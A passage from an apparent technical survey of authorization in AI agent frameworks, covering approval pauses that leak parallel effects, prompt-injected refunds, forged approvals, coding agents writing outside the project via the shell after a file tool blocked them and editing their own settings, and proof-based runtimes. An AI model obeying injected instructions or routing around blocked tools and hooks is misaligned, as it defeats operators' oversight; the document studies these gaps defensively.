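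The total of 215 is weak evidence of how often this would happen in practice, because Khan picked tasks that tend to cause it. Khan's workflow also put the approval pause on one branch and the consequential effect on another, so the effect that leaked had no pause in front of it. Khan acknowledges that a leak in every such case is close to what one would predict from how LangGraph schedules a step. The experiment shows that live models produce the combination of calls needed for a leak, but not that a refund tool with its own approval requirement would pay out early. The 363 effects that stayed behind the gate suggest that it wouldn't.

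On tasks that Khan did not write, the combination hardly appeared. τ-bench is a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations for shops and airlines. In 431 turns where GPT-4o or Claude used tools, 71 replies contained a consequential write, such as changing an order, and none of those also contained a harmless read. GPT-4o put several writes into one reply in nine of its 52 cases, and Claude never did. The models mostly looked things up in parallel and then wrote one step at a time. Khan therefore calls the gap latent, because the models' habits, rather than the frameworks, kept the combination from occurring.

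Those habits depend on the task. Khan gave GPT-4o five jobs that each needed two consequential steps, such as deploying software and announcing it, and it requested both steps in one reply in all 500 runs. Many τ-bench tasks also need at least two writes (45 of 115 for shops and 15 of 50 for airlines), but GPT-4o usually spread them over several replies, so needing two writes doesn't by itself lead the model to request them together. Hostile text can also trigger the leak. When Khan placed an instruction to issue a refund in a support ticket, GPT-4o complied in a way that triggered the leak in 95 of 100 runs, Llama in 19, Claude in seven and Gemini 3.5 Flash in none. The refund executed during the pause in all 121 cases.

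There is little evidence about real deployments. Khan found 13 public reports of related failures, mostly repeated work and frameworks mishandling several open pauses at once. None described an effect that went ahead while someone was still deciding whether to approve it. An operator might not notice such an effect, or might blame the tool, but the reports don't show that this has happened.

### The same tests on Temporal

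A developer worried by these results might switch to a durable-execution engine, which records each completed step so a program can recover from a crash. Khan ran the same tests on Temporal (server version 1.31.2), a widely used engine of this type, with automatic retries turned off so they could not cause a repeat.

Temporal fixed one of the problems. After a forced restart during an approval wait, it returned the earlier step's recorded result instead of running the step again, so the effect happened exactly once. But an effect in a parallel branch still executed while the workflow waited for approval, and a later rejection could not undo it. An activity, Temporal's name for a unit of work such as a tool call, also completed its effect after its deadline. Cancellation worked if the activity regularly reported back to Temporal, because Temporal delivers cancellations through those reports.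 Without them, the effect still happened after the caller had learned of the cancellation.

Khan does not count the parallel effect against Temporal, because Temporal's documentation never implies that waiting in one branch pauses the others, and it describes the cancellation and timeout behaviour. Temporal and LangGraph did the same thing during the pause, and Khan judges them differently only because their users had reason to expect different behaviour.

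### A bypass, or a narrower gate than users assume?

Khan therefore claims that there is a "contract mismatch", in which operators have reason to assume a stronger guarantee than the frameworks deliver. Khan leaves it to the maintainers to say whether any particular gap is a bug or a design choice.

The documentation supports the claim about expectations, because a manager who read it could reasonably conclude that nothing would happen until the answer arrived. LangChain describes the LangGraph control as a way to "pause graph execution", without limiting the pause to one branch, and its *Human-in-the-loop* describes an interrupt that "halts execution". OpenAI tells developers that "the run pauses until you approve or reject it".

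Framework designers also have a good case for letting other branches continue while one waits for approval. People run branches in parallel so that one doesn't have to wait for another, and a pause that froze everything would hold up harmless lookups until a manager responded. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a design for business software, explicitly aims to keep one risky operation from blocking the whole session. An agent that needs approval receives a "pending" notice and can work on other tasks in the meantime.

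Some projects also state the narrower scope openly. In *Interrupt parallel branch execution*, a thread on LangChain's forum, a developer called gui asked how a failed safety check could stop an agent running beside it. The reply explained that LangGraph's interrupt is a pause and never aborts a parallel branch. An ordinary exception does cancel the other branches, but only once the check has finished, so the reply recommended running the check first if any leakage would be unacceptable. Strands Agents' *Interrupts* says that concurrent tools "that are not interrupted will execute". The TypeScript version of Strands also has a hook that can pause a whole batch of tool calls before any of them runs, which would have stopped the shop's email.

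Khan argues that a framework with parallel branches has three options. It can make every effect in the step wait for all pending approvals, which gives up some parallelism. It can let effects through while approvals are pending. Or it can check each effect against a record of people's decisions just before releasing it, and this check can run inside or outside the framework.

Under the formal statement of non-bypassability, the answer depends on *C*, the set of effects that the policy covers. If the shop's policy covers only refunds, the email is not in *C* and the check has not failed. If the policy also covers messages about refunds, the email is a covered effect with no "allow" decision before it. Mediation is then incomplete because nobody put a check in front of the email, not because the email evaded one.

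"Narrower gate" therefore describes the result better than "bypass". Khan defends the contract with the example of an operator who requires approval before a refund and expects the refund to wait, but the sweep suggests that a refund with its own gate does wait. The effects at risk are those the operator expected the gate on another action to cover. The shop can protect them by requiring approval for both actions or by sending the email after the refund. The late effects after cancellation are harder to excuse as a matter of scope, because the run's own tool acts after the framework reports that the run has stopped.

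### Authorization tests on four frameworks

Khan assumes an honest operator and tests timing. Lazer, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks*, instead assume an attacker who can supply instructions, files or messages but has not taken over the machine. They ran twelve experiments on LangChain, LangGraph, AutoGen (Microsoft's older framework) and OpenClaw (an open-source agent with its own runtime). All four used gpt-4o-mini, a small model. They counted an attack as successful only if it caused the unauthorized effect, not if the model merely proposed it.

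Three experiments concerned access to files, and each gave the same result on all four frameworks.

Task-specific authorization failed in every framework. The agent was asked to summarize a report, but it also had tools for reading, encoding and writing files, and hostile instructions led it to use them on a secret file. The frameworks didn't stop this because the agent was allowed to use each tool, and nothing checked whether the task called for it.

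A file check also failed because its result had become stale. The application approved a file path, the path then came to refer to a different file, and the agent read the new file under the old approval. This violates the condition that the policy state behind an "allow" must still be in force when the effect occurs.

Directory containment held in all four configurations, which refused to open files outside the agent's assigned folder when an untrusted list pointed to them. The LangChain, LangGraph and AutoGen configurations worked out each file's true location before opening it, and OpenClaw relied on a sandbox.

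Checks also prevented attacks when one agent passed requests to another. On all four frameworks, a privileged agent read and disclosed a protected file when nothing checked who had authorized the request, and adding a check before the handover prevented this. A forged claim of approval also succeeded on all four until a separate component had to verify it. In another experiment, a restricted component decoded a hostile instruction and passed it to one that could write files. Three frameworks created the file specified in the instruction, and LangChain created one with the wrong name because of a decoding error.

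These results are more informative about applications than about frameworks. Lazer and colleagues wrote some of the protective checks themselves, and they warn that the results describe their configurations rather than guarantees built into the frameworks. The file experiments gave the same results on four quite different frameworks because each outcome depended on whether the application had a suitable check at the point of use.

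### Thirteen experiments on command-line agents

Coding agents come with more of their checks built in. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) took 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks and looked for the equivalent of each in these agents. They judged 11 to be present with essentially the same meaning and 65 to be missing, including most of the protections. In another 26, the function exists but its protection depends on the model's cooperation or on a check that another route bypasses. The remaining 14 work differently enough that the usual reasoning doesn't apply.

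Most of these verdicts are based on documentation and design, 84 of them entirely. Li and colleagues tested 25 mechanisms in thirteen experiments on Claude Code 2.1.289, Codex CLI 0.160.0 and Gemini CLI 0.62.0, inside containers with no internet access. In some runs, a script issued the tool calls to show what the software would block regardless of what a model did. In others, the model gpt-6.1-sol decided what to do. The results matched the earlier analysis for 16 mechanisms, made it more precise for seven, and changed the verdict for two from "missing" to present but weakly protected.

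The clearest result is that Gemini CLI's file tool blocks writes outside the project folder even in the mode that turns off permission prompts, but its shell tool allows them in that mode. The real model wrote the file through the shell in all five runs, in four of them after the file tool had blocked the write. Claude Code and Codex CLI also let the shell write outside the project folder in their equivalent modes. In their default modes, Codex CLI confines the process with a sandbox enforced by the operating system's kernel, and Claude Code asks the user.

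With prompts off, all three agents could also edit their own settings files, and Gemini CLI's agent could do so even in a more restricted mode. Li and colleagues did not test whether the programs then adopted the changes. Claude Code can load its hooks from such files, so if it adopted the changes, its agent could tamper with its own checks. Claude Code's command for stopping a task also reported success while the process kept running, a failure that Khan's cancellation tests would predict.

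Two of the products can use a second model to approve actions. Li and colleagues tested each of these monitors with five kinds of failed reply, including malformed text, an empty answer and a dropped connection. Both monitors blocked the action every time, after one to three minutes of retries. The monitors read text that the agent controls, but Li and colleagues did not test whether it could mislead them.

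Li and colleagues also graded common defences against Anderson's three requirements. Rules in a prompt met none of them. Hooks on tool calls received full marks for being non-bypassable and tamper-proof and partial marks for being verifiable. Those marks seem generous given the experimental results, and Li and colleagues themselves note that a check outside the model is non-bypassable only for the path it covers.

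### What tests of this kind can establish

The failures are conclusive for the versions tested. A pause in LangGraph 1.2.7 doesn't hold back parallel effects in the same step, but a later release might fix this. LangGraph is the only framework Khan checked across two releases.

Passing a test is weaker evidence than failing one. If a framework held 363 of 363 effects, the true failure rate among workflows generated in the same way could still be nearly 1%, and an attacker would not choose a workflow at random. Li and colleagues repeated each real-model test five times. Even if all five runs give the same result, the true rate of that result could be as low as 57%, so they report only that they saw no exception.

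It also matters whether a success came from the software or from the model. In Li and colleagues' scripted runs, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI overwrote a file that somebody else had just changed, because their writing tools don't check for such changes. With a real model, the other person's change survived in all 99 valid runs across the three agents, because the model reread the file or added to the end of it. Anyone who tested only with a real model might have concluded that all three agents had this check. Similarly, when Lazer and colleagues tried to make agents run destructive shell commands, three of the four frameworks passed because the model never tried to run the commands. On LangChain, the model did try and the approval step stopped it, so only that run tested the approval step.

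None of the three evaluations estimates how often these failures occur in ordinary use, which would require records from real deployments. They also cannot rule out routes to failure that nobody thought to try. Khan's random workflows come closest to a systematic search, but they vary only the shape of the graph, in one framework, with one kind of pause.

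## Can analysis of the code show that a check always runs?

Analyzing a program's code can cover routes that nobody thought to test, because it works from the text instead of a sample of runs. At best, it can show that every route to a listed operation passes through a check. IBM researchers tried this in 2002 on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Their methods also work for agents, though less completely.

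### Hooks inside the Linux kernel

Linux Security Modules (LSM) is a set of authorization hooks that developers inserted by hand into the kernel's source code. At each hook, the kernel calls a module chosen by the administrator, which allows or denies the operation.

If the developers had put the checks at the system-call boundary, where ordinary programs make requests to the kernel, it would have been easy to show that a check always runs. But a check there might approve one file, and the kernel might open another if somebody swaps them in between. A hook deeper in the kernel checks the object that the kernel is about to use, but any kernel function could touch a protected object, so there is no single place to confirm that a check runs. Agent developers face a similar choice between a hook on tool calls and a check beside the code that sends the payment.

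Edwards, Jaeger and Zhang (2002), in *Runtime Verification of Authorization Hook Placement for the Linux Security Modules Framework*, use four terms to state what needs verifying:

- A security-sensitive operation is any operation that affects the system's security.
- Controlled operations are a subset of these, chosen so that a program cannot reach any of the others without going through one. In the kernel, they are reads and writes of fields in certain data structures, such as those for files and processes.
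- An authorization hook is a check in the code.
- A policy operation is what the hook authorizes, in terms that an administrator would use, such as "read this file".

The task is to show that hooks authorize every controlled operation for the right policy operations.

### Looking for inconsistencies in a log

Edwards and colleagues had no list of the permissions each operation should require, so they assumed that developers had placed most hooks correctly. Unusual authorizations for an operation were therefore probably a mistake.

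They modified a compiler so that the kernel logged each controlled operation and authorization with the system call it belonged to. They then ran benchmarks, a vulnerability scanner, a kernel compilation and their own test programs on Linux 2.4.16, and searched the log for violations of simple rules. One rule was that the same operation in the same system call with the same inputs should have the same authorizations, whichever path the kernel took to reach it.

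One of the bugs involved a field in the kernel's record of an open file. The field names the file's "owner", the process that the kernel notifies about activity on the file. When a program set the owner directly, the kernel ran two hooks, a general one for commands of that family and a specific one for setting an owner. But the command for removing a lease, a kind of claim on a file, changed the same field after running only the general hook. The log therefore showed two authorizations for the field when a program set the owner directly, but only one when it removed a lease.

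A hook ran on both routes, so checking only whether a hook had run would have found nothing wrong. *Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement* (Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger, 2002) therefore distinguishes two properties. Complete mediation, in the paper's narrow sense, means that some hook runs before each controlled operation. Complete authorization means that the hooks that run are the ones the operation requires. The lease command had complete mediation but not complete authorization. The formal statement of non-bypassability is closer to complete authorization, because it requires an "allow" for the specific effect that occurs.

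Edwards and colleagues found two more placement bugs. Another command could change which signal the kernel sends about a file without calling the specific hook. An old version of the call that sets a process's groups had no hook, although the newer version did. The standard C library no longer used the old version, so ordinary programs never ran it, and the researchers had to write a special program to reach it. Developers fixed all three bugs.

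The developers handled a fourth anomaly differently. The kernel checks permission again on every ordinary read, because the permission may have changed since the program opened the file. But a program that had mapped the file into its memory could keep reading it without another check. The developers decided that files that need the repeated check must not be mapped.

The method can only find problems in code that runs, because a missing hook in code that never runs does not appear in the log. One of the main benchmarks ran only about 20% of the kernel's code.

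### Why one run can refute the claim and no number can prove it

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which policies a system can enforce by monitoring a program and stopping it before a violation. Such a monitor can use only the steps taken so far in the current run, not future steps or other possible runs. It can therefore enforce only safety properties, which require that some bad thing never happens. An execution that violates a safety property does so at some finite point, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. Access control is a safety property because it is violated as soon as the program attempts a forbidden operation.

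Non-bypassability is also a safety property. If the shop's 240 dollars go out without a prior "allow", no later event can undo the violation. One violation therefore proves that the check can be bypassed, but no number of clean runs proves that it always runs, because each run follows only one path. A program with 30 independent yes-or-no branches in a row has more than a billion possible paths, and loops can make the number unlimited. Schneider does not class compilers and theorem provers as monitors, because they analyse the program itself and can draw conclusions about all its executions.

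A theory of monitors doesn't show that the monitor receives every step. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) extends the theory to tool-using agents and defines a gate that receives each proposed action and can allow it, block it or substitute another. The gate is sound if the actions it lets through never begin with a forbidden sequence. But the definition doesn't cover a payment that a library sends without proposing it to the gate.

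*Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) states this assumption explicitly. It proves that every effect falls within the authority granted to the agent if two premises hold. First, each call has a contract that lists everything the call might do. Second, every effect passes an enforcement point that compares the contract with the grant. The paper describes the first premise as harder to satisfy, since nobody can fully inspect an outside company's service, and a wrong contract breaks the guarantee silently. Analysis of the agent's code could help establish the second premise.

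### Types for checked and unchecked objects

Zhang and colleagues wanted to cover the kernel code that the benchmarks had missed. They used CQUAL, a tool that lets programmers add labels called type qualifiers to the variables in a C program. Their method has three rules:

1. Every controlled object starts as "unchecked".
2. A function that performs a controlled operation on an object accepts only a "checked" one.
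3. Only a hook changes an object from "unchecked" to "checked".

CQUAL then follows objects from function to function without running the program. It accepts a checked object where an unchecked one is expected, but not the reverse. If an object can reach a controlled operation in another function without passing a hook, CQUAL reports a type error, because that function requires a checked object. A separate analysis covers operations in the same function as the hook. The kernel has too many objects and functions to label by hand, so Zhang and colleagues used a modified compiler and scripts to add most of the labels.

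These two labels are enough only for complete mediation. In the file-owner example, the general hook would have made the file "checked", and the lease command would have passed. Complete authorization needs a different label for each hook, plus combined labels for operations that need several hooks. For example, removing a file from a directory requires permission to search the directory, write to it and remove files from it. The analyst has to know these requirements in advance, and Zhang and colleagues took them from the run-time logs.

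CQUAL reported 524 type errors in four parts of Linux 2.4.9. Most were false alarms, many caused by harmless functions that initialise an object or count its users. Marking those functions as safe reduced the count to 126.

Zhang and colleagues showed that an attacker could exploit one of the errors. When a program asked to lock a file, the hook checked the file, but the kernel then looked it up again by its number. If another part of the program made the number refer to a different file between the check and the second lookup, the kernel locked a file that the hook had never checked. Logging would probably have missed this, because harmless test programs don't switch files at that moment. Lazer and colleagues found the same kind of mistake, a stale file approval, in their tests of agent frameworks.

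The method can also miss errors. If the code replaced a checked object with one taken from inside another data structure, CQUAL treated the new object as checked too. Zhang and colleagues knew how to fix this but had not yet done so. They also left out global variables, which made up less than 2% of controlled objects, and assumed that programs could reach sensitive data only through the types of object on their list. If CQUAL had reported no errors, that would therefore have been good evidence that a check always ran, but not proof.

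### What a soundness theorem covers

A soundness theorem for an analysis guarantees that it misses no violation of a defined kind. Skalka, Darais and colleagues, in *Types and Abstract Interpretation for Authorization Hook Advice*, prove one for a type-and-effect system, in which the type of a piece of code also describes the events that the code may cause and their order. They rebuilt the file-owner bug as a small program in which an ordinary user ends up receiving data from a file that belongs to root, the administrator. In words, its effect is:

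The code checks the general permission and reads root's data. It then sends the data to the user, either directly or after checking the set-owner permission.

A second stage works out where information can go under each possible outcome of the checks. It shows that root's data reaches the user whenever the general check succeeds. This happens even if the policy denies the user permission to set the owner, because the program can take the first branch.

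According to the theorem, the analysis predicts every case in which a well-typed program can pass information to someone the policy forbids to have it. The theorem applies to a small language that Skalka and colleagues designed for the purpose. They translated the kernel code into it by hand, so the result for the file-owner bug depends on their translation. The theorem covers only direct flows, in which the program passes data along, not cases where somebody infers a secret from the program's behavior. The analysis can also raise false alarms. In a model of a web server, it flagged a flow from the password file to outside clients that occurs only after a hook has approved it, and the programmer had to judge whether the flow was acceptable.

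Work on the full kernel has continued without a guarantee this strong. *PeX*, by Zhang, Shen and colleagues, searches Linux for missing, inconsistent and redundant permission checks. Much of the difficulty is working out which function an indirect call reaches, and *PeX* uses the kernel's own interfaces to do this. *KubeCap* (2026) uses a language model to extract rules about when a system call triggers a check for one of the kernel's special privileges. Of the 97 rules the researchers inspected by hand, 77 matched the kernel's code. A model could therefore help draft a list of requirements, but someone would have to correct it before using it in a proof.

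### Applying the method to the refund

The shop first has to list its controlled operations, which can be hard. *Leveraging “Choice” to Automate Authorization Hook Placement* (Muthukumaran, Jaeger and Ganapathy, 2012) reports that developers had no agreed definition of a security-sensitive operation. For the X server, which manages windows on Unix systems, developers proposed authorization hooks in 2003, deployed them in 2007 and added more later. The paper suggests, as a rule of thumb, that if a client's request determines which object a server fetches, or what the server does with it, the server should authorize that choice. In the shop, the model chooses the order and the amount, so the check should cover both.

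Suppose that all the shop's payments go through one function, *send_payment*, which attaches the payment key and contacts the payment company. This is the controlled operation, "issue a refund" is the policy operation, and the hook is the shop's check. Each payment request starts as "unchecked". The check turns it into "refund-approved", and *send_payment* accepts nothing else. An analyser then follows every route to *send_payment*:

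| Route | What arrives at *send_payment* | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refund tool | A refund-approved request | Accepted |
| Goodwill function | An unchecked request | Type error |
| Goodwill function, after checking only that the customer has an account | An account-checked request | Type error, because the wrong check ran |
| Refund tool, with code that alters the amount after the check | An approved request with a new amount | Type error only if every alteration resets the label to "unchecked" |
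| Nightly refund script, stored separately | Outside the analysed program | No report |

The goodwill function is the unguarded route, and the analyser finds it without anyone having to issue a goodwill payment. The shop can fix it by adding a check for goodwill payments with its own label and making *send_payment* accept that label too. The nightly script is more worrying because the analysis doesn't cover it. The shop has to include it in the analysis or remove the script's payment key.

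Even if the analysis found no errors, it would prove only part of the formal statement. The labels show that an approval came before the payment and, if nobody can alter an approved request, that the amount paid is the amount approved. They don't expire when a manager withdraws the approval. Ordinary types also don't prevent the program from sending an approved request twice, although some languages can enforce single use. *send_payment* therefore has to check for withdrawn approvals and repeated requests when it runs. The shop must also keep the payment key away from all other code.

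### What gets in the way in Python and JavaScript

*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) proposes a similar test for agent software: a check tied to the current user or session should "dominate" every operation on a resource such as a workspace or credential. A check dominates an operation if every path from the start of the program to the operation goes through the check. To verify this, an analyser needs a call graph, a map of which functions can call which others. A complete call graph is hard to build for Python and JavaScript programs.

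One reason is dynamic dispatch, in which the program decides at run time which function a call will run. Agent frameworks depend on it. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) reports that LangChain, LangGraph and LlamaIndex look up the tool name supplied by the model in a table and run whichever tool they find. An analyser has to assume that the line that makes the call can run any tool in the table. This does little harm if a check always runs just before that line, because the check then covers every tool. But none of the three frameworks runs an authorization check on the arguments by default. The usual validation covers only their form, such as whether an amount is a number.

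Reflection is harder to handle because it lets a program find a function or field by a name assembled at run time, so the code that triggers a payment may never contain the payment function's name. *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness* (2026) examines calls that analysers miss in Java programs. The researchers asked a coding agent to rewrite the code at 47 such places so that an analyser could follow it, and the agent succeeded at 30. The other 17 used library functions that have no safe replacement, or behaved in ways that no analyser could determine without running the program. Python and JavaScript let programs change themselves more freely than Java does, so the share of unsolvable cases could well be higher.

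Third-party packages add code that the shop did not write and may not be able to read. The analyser has to examine every package or rely on a summary of what each one does, and an update can make the summary wrong. Some Python packages also contain compiled code that a Python analyser can't follow.

The developer's analysis can't cover code that the model writes later. The framework could analyse each new program just before running it, but the program might use any of the features above, or replace the check itself. Python gives little protection against code replacing a check in the same process. *Agenra* (2026) describes an authorization system with a formally verified core, which uses Python object identity to keep the agent from changing the policy or issuing its own approvals, but acknowledges that this does not isolate arbitrary Python code. The "refund-approved" label would have the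 same weakness, since hostile code in the same process could attach it to a request without running the check.

A developer can still catch simple mistakes with a linter, a tool that scans code for suspicious patterns. SoundGate, the program Khan built to hold effects until somebody decides, includes one. The developer registers the functions that cause effects, and the linter flags any direct call to them that bypasses SoundGate's wrapper. It would flag the goodwill function if it called *send_payment* by name. Khan acknowledges that the linter can't follow dynamic dispatch or look inside third-party packages, so it would miss a goodwill function that found *send_payment* in a table or paid through the payment company's own library. If the developer forgets the wrapper and the linter misses the call, the effect goes ahead silently. Khan recommends relying on the wrapper and linter only where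 the operating system can't restrict what the tool reaches.

### Analysing the tools and confining the rest

Researchers have begun to build analysers specifically for agents. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) mentions several, including AgentProof, which verifies the structure of workflow graphs, and Agent Audit, which examines how data and privileges move through Python agents. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) combines code analysis with sandboxes, so the analysis doesn't have to predict every detail of what a tool will do.

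One example is a tool that writes a file, as described, but also sends usage statistics over the network. The analysis lists the tool's possible effects by searching for calls to library functions, such as those that write files or open connections. It finds the undisclosed network connection without running the tool. It can't determine which file the tool will write, however, because the model supplies the path later. If the policy allows writing only in the project folder, an analyser used alone would have to reject the tool.

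The tool's developer therefore wraps each effect in a small sandbox that checks the actual path or network address, known only at run time, just before the effect happens. Each call supplies its own policy for the sandbox. Since the developer might forget a sandbox or alter the policy, a second analysis verifies statically that every effect has a sandbox and that nothing in the tool can modify the policy before it gets there.

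Adam and colleagues tested a prototype on a tool server written in Rust. They used three scenarios, each with one version that the user intended and one that broke the policy. In one scenario, the agent publishes a project that contains either harmless settings or a secret key. They recorded sessions with a real model and replayed them under each protection:

| Protection | Intended versions allowed | Harmful versions blocked |
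|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One fixed sandbox around the server | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Code analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Code analysis with small sandboxes | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The three scenarios, all chosen by the designers, show that the combination can work but not how often it would. The prototype also received a suitable policy for every request, which a person or another model would have to write in a real system. If the tool runs on somebody else's server, the user also needs proof that the server is running the analyzed code.

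Rust's strict types help the analysis classify effects reliably. Adam and colleagues expect that a sound analysis of Python or JavaScript would be much harder to build and would reject more harmless tools. In any language, their analysis stops where a tool calls a shell command, a database or a web service. For shell commands, the prototype holds back file changes until the command ends, then checks them against the policy. It sends network requests through a filter that permits only listed domains, but the filter can't distinguish reading a post on a permitted site from publishing one.

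## Can a framework be built so that an unchecked action is impossible to write?

The shop's goodwill function could skip the check because Python lets any function contact the payment company. A developer can use a framework that runs the agent's code in a language with no instruction for contacting anyone, instead of searching for such functions. The code can only produce a request, and a separate program, the interpreter, checks the request before carrying it out.

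A framework can make an unchecked action impossible to write if the agent's code is pure, meaning it computes a result from its inputs and does nothing else. Pure code can add up an invoice or describe a refund, but it can't email the invoice or issue the refund. A less strict approach uses object capabilities, which are unforgeable references that let whatever code holds them use a particular object. A Python function can open a network connection by importing a library, but in a capability language, other code must first pass the function a network object.

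Haskell has long separated pure code from code that causes effects. *The Two Boundaries*, a 2026 paper on governing AI workflows, contrasts Haskell's method, in which the compiler enforces purity through types, with withholding the means to act at runtime. But a Haskell program that is allowed to cause effects causes them directly, without a check that each one is authorized.

### Programs that can only ask

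McCann (2026), in *Intent-Driven Computing*, adds that decision. In McCann's language, a program that wants something done produces an intent, a piece of data that names an action, a target and parameters. The keyword for this is "ask". A governance interpreter *G* takes the policy *P*, the intent *i* and the context *c*, such as the approvals on file. It returns a decision and a record *r*, which the runtime adds to a ledger *L*. Every step that a program takes follows one of four rules:

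| Rule | When it applies | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Pure | The next step is ordinary computation | The program moves on, and *P* and *L* stay the same |
| Allow | The program asks for *i*, and *G(P, i, c) = (allow, r)* | The runtime performs *realize(i)*, gives the program the result and adds *r* to *L* |
| Deny | The program asks for *i*, and *G(P, i, c) = (deny, r)* | The program receives "denied", and the runtime adds *r* to *L* |
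| Escalate | The program asks for *i*, and *G(P, i, c) = (escalate, r)* | The program is suspended, and the runtime adds *r* to *L* |

The Non-Bypass theorem states that no sequence of steps leads to a realized effect except through the Allow rule. The proof follows from the rules themselves, because only Allow contains *realize*, the operation that performs the effect. Allow applies only when *G* has returned "allow" for that same intent.

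The proof is short because most of it follows directly from the definition of the language. If somebody added a fifth rule that let programs call a native library, the proof would fail. The theorem therefore applies to a real runtime only if the runtime offers programs nothing beyond what these four rules allow.

Within the model, the result is quite close to the formal statement of non-bypassability. The runtime realizes the exact intent that *G* approved, so nothing can change the arguments in between. The decision and the effect also happen in a single step, so the manager can't withdraw approval between them. In a running system, the decision and the effect take time, and the model doesn't cover what happens during that time.

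The model also leaves out approvals that arrive later. None of McCann's rules resumes a suspended program, so in the model a refund that needs a manager's approval is never paid. An implementation has to resume such requests, and Non-Bypass doesn't cover the code that does it. If that code didn't call *G* again before paying the refund, it could pay on Thursday based on an approval from Monday.

### The refund tool, rewritten

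In a simplified notation based on McCann's, the shop's refund tool might look like this:

```
refund(order, amount):
    record = ask(read, orders, order)
    if amount > record.paid:
        return "more than the customer paid"
    return ask(refund, payments, order, amount)
```

The 100-dollar rule is in the policy, not the tool. The policy might allow refunds up to 100 dollars, allow larger ones with an approval on file, and escalate the rest. When the customer wants 240 dollars back for the lamp, the last line produces an intent for that amount, *G* finds no approval, and the program stops there.

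A developer who uses this language can no longer write several of the shop's earlier mistakes:

- A goodwill function can't pay the customer directly. It has to ask, and *G* then decides.
- A library can't contact the payment company in the background, if the library is written in the same language.
- No code can turn an approved refund of 80 dollars into one of 800, because the runtime pays the amount in the intent that it checked.

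The payment key can stay with the runtime because the program never builds the payment request itself. A reviewer can also find every contact with the outside world by searching the code for "ask".

Other mistakes remain easy to write. The agent can still ask for three refunds of 80 dollars. If the shop offers an intent for running shell commands, *G* still has to predict what a command will do. The nightly refund script, written in Python and stored elsewhere, is unaffected.

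McCann built a refund agent of this kind and ran it on 200 simulated requests. The agent produced 847 intents, of which the interpreter allowed 423, denied 312 and escalated 112. Because the ledger keeps every intent, McCann could replay them under a new policy. Raising the refund limit from 500 to 1,000 dollars would have allowed 89 of the 312 denied intents. The replay can't show which intents the agent would have produced next if those refunds had gone through. Checking and recording an intent took about half a millisecond, nearly all of it spent writing to the ledger.

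### What the machine-checked proofs cover

The language belongs to a system called Mashin, and 454 theorems about it have been checked in Rocq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (McCann, 2026) presents the main theorem, which is that every program run through Mashin's governance operator has a property named *gov_safe*. This property permits an effect only while a flag is true. The flag starts as false, and a governance check sets it to true.

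*gov_safe* is weaker than its name suggests. The flag becomes true whether the check allows or denies the action, so the property, like Faramesh's weaker invariant, still holds if the runtime pays a refund that the check denied. Nothing sets the flag back to false, so the property also holds if the runtime checks one refund and then pays a hundred others unchecked.

McCann defines the governance operator to run its checks before every request and perform no effect if one of them fails. A separate theorem proves that a denied request causes no input or output. Anyone relying on the proofs should also read the operator's definition, because *gov_safe* alone doesn't rule out much worse operators. The model also handles only one request at a time, so it doesn't cover parallel branches like the ones where Khan's effects escaped.

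All of this concerns a mathematical model of Mashin. To connect the model with the running software, McCann compared the runtime's decisions with the specification's on randomly generated requests. On the 188th request, the runtime refused a command that the specification allowed, because a permission was missing from one of the runtime's lists. This bug happened to fail closed. After the fix, more than 70,000 random requests produced no disagreement. The guarantee still depends on the Erlang virtual machine (which runs Mashin), the tool that converts the proved code into executable code, the operating system and the hardware.

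### Programs that the agent writes

Many languages have a function, often called "eval", that runs text as a program. If an agent can write and run its own code, the framework must also prevent it from using such a function to start a program with Python's ordinary powers, because that program could bypass the restrictions on the agent's original code.

*Governed Metaprogramming for Intelligent Systems* (McCann, 2026) treats starting a program as an effect like any other. The agent builds the new program as a tree of data, which pure code can inspect and edit. To run the program, the agent must submit the tree to the interpreter. The interpreter lists the effects the program could request, the models it would use and its estimated cost, and rejects the program if it needs a permission the agent lacks. If the program runs, each of its effects still has to pass the ordinary check.

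This design has its own no-bypass theorem, which states that no sequence of pure steps turns a tree into a running program. McCann derives it from five assumptions about the runtime, including that programs have no eval function and that every route from data to execution passes through the interpreter. Together these assumptions almost amount to the theorem, so the hard part is building a runtime that satisfies them.

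### Reading a module's list of imports

Mashin originally relied on code inspection to satisfy its assumption of purity. The modules that plan each workflow step were written in Elixir, and the system confirmed that none imported anything capable of input or output. But *Certified Purity for Cognitive Workflow Executors* (McCann, 2026) lists five ways around this check. An Elixir module can choose a function by name at runtime, evaluate text as code, load a native library, start an outside program or load another module.

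McCann's solution is to compile these modules to WebAssembly, a low-level format that browsers also use to run untrusted code. A WebAssembly module must declare in its file every outside function it might call. The host program supplies those functions when it loads the module, and the module cannot call any others.

The inspection therefore only has to compare the list of imports with a whitelist. Some whitelisted functions handle data, such as those for text, arithmetic and memory. The others build requests but never carry them out. For example, the function for web requests adds a description of the request to a list, which the interpreter checks and processes after the module has finished.

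The argument that this is enough is by induction. Code inside the module can call only imported functions or other code inside the module. Every imported function is on the whitelist and so has no outside effect. The same limit applies to calls through a table, where the module picks the function at run time, because the table holds only functions of these two kinds. So no chain of calls reaches an outside effect. Nobody has to work out what the module's code does, which avoids the difficulty that defeats analysers of Python.

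The result of the inspection goes into a purity certificate, which contains:

- a hash of the module's file;
- a hash of the purity proof, which is the list of imports, the category of each one and the conclusion "pure" or "impure";
- a digital signature over both hashes;
- the certifier's identity, the time, the whitelist version and the format version.

Before a module runs, a gate verifies the signature and both hashes. It then reads the module's imports again, compares them with the proof and the current whitelist, and confirms that the conclusion is "pure". As McCann describes it, the gate would reject a module with an unlisted import even if someone had certified it with a stolen signing key, because the gate reads the imports itself. This contradicts McCann's warning that someone who stole the key could certify any module and get it past the gate. The stolen key would be more useful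 for deceiving an outside organisation that accepted the certificate without inspecting the module.

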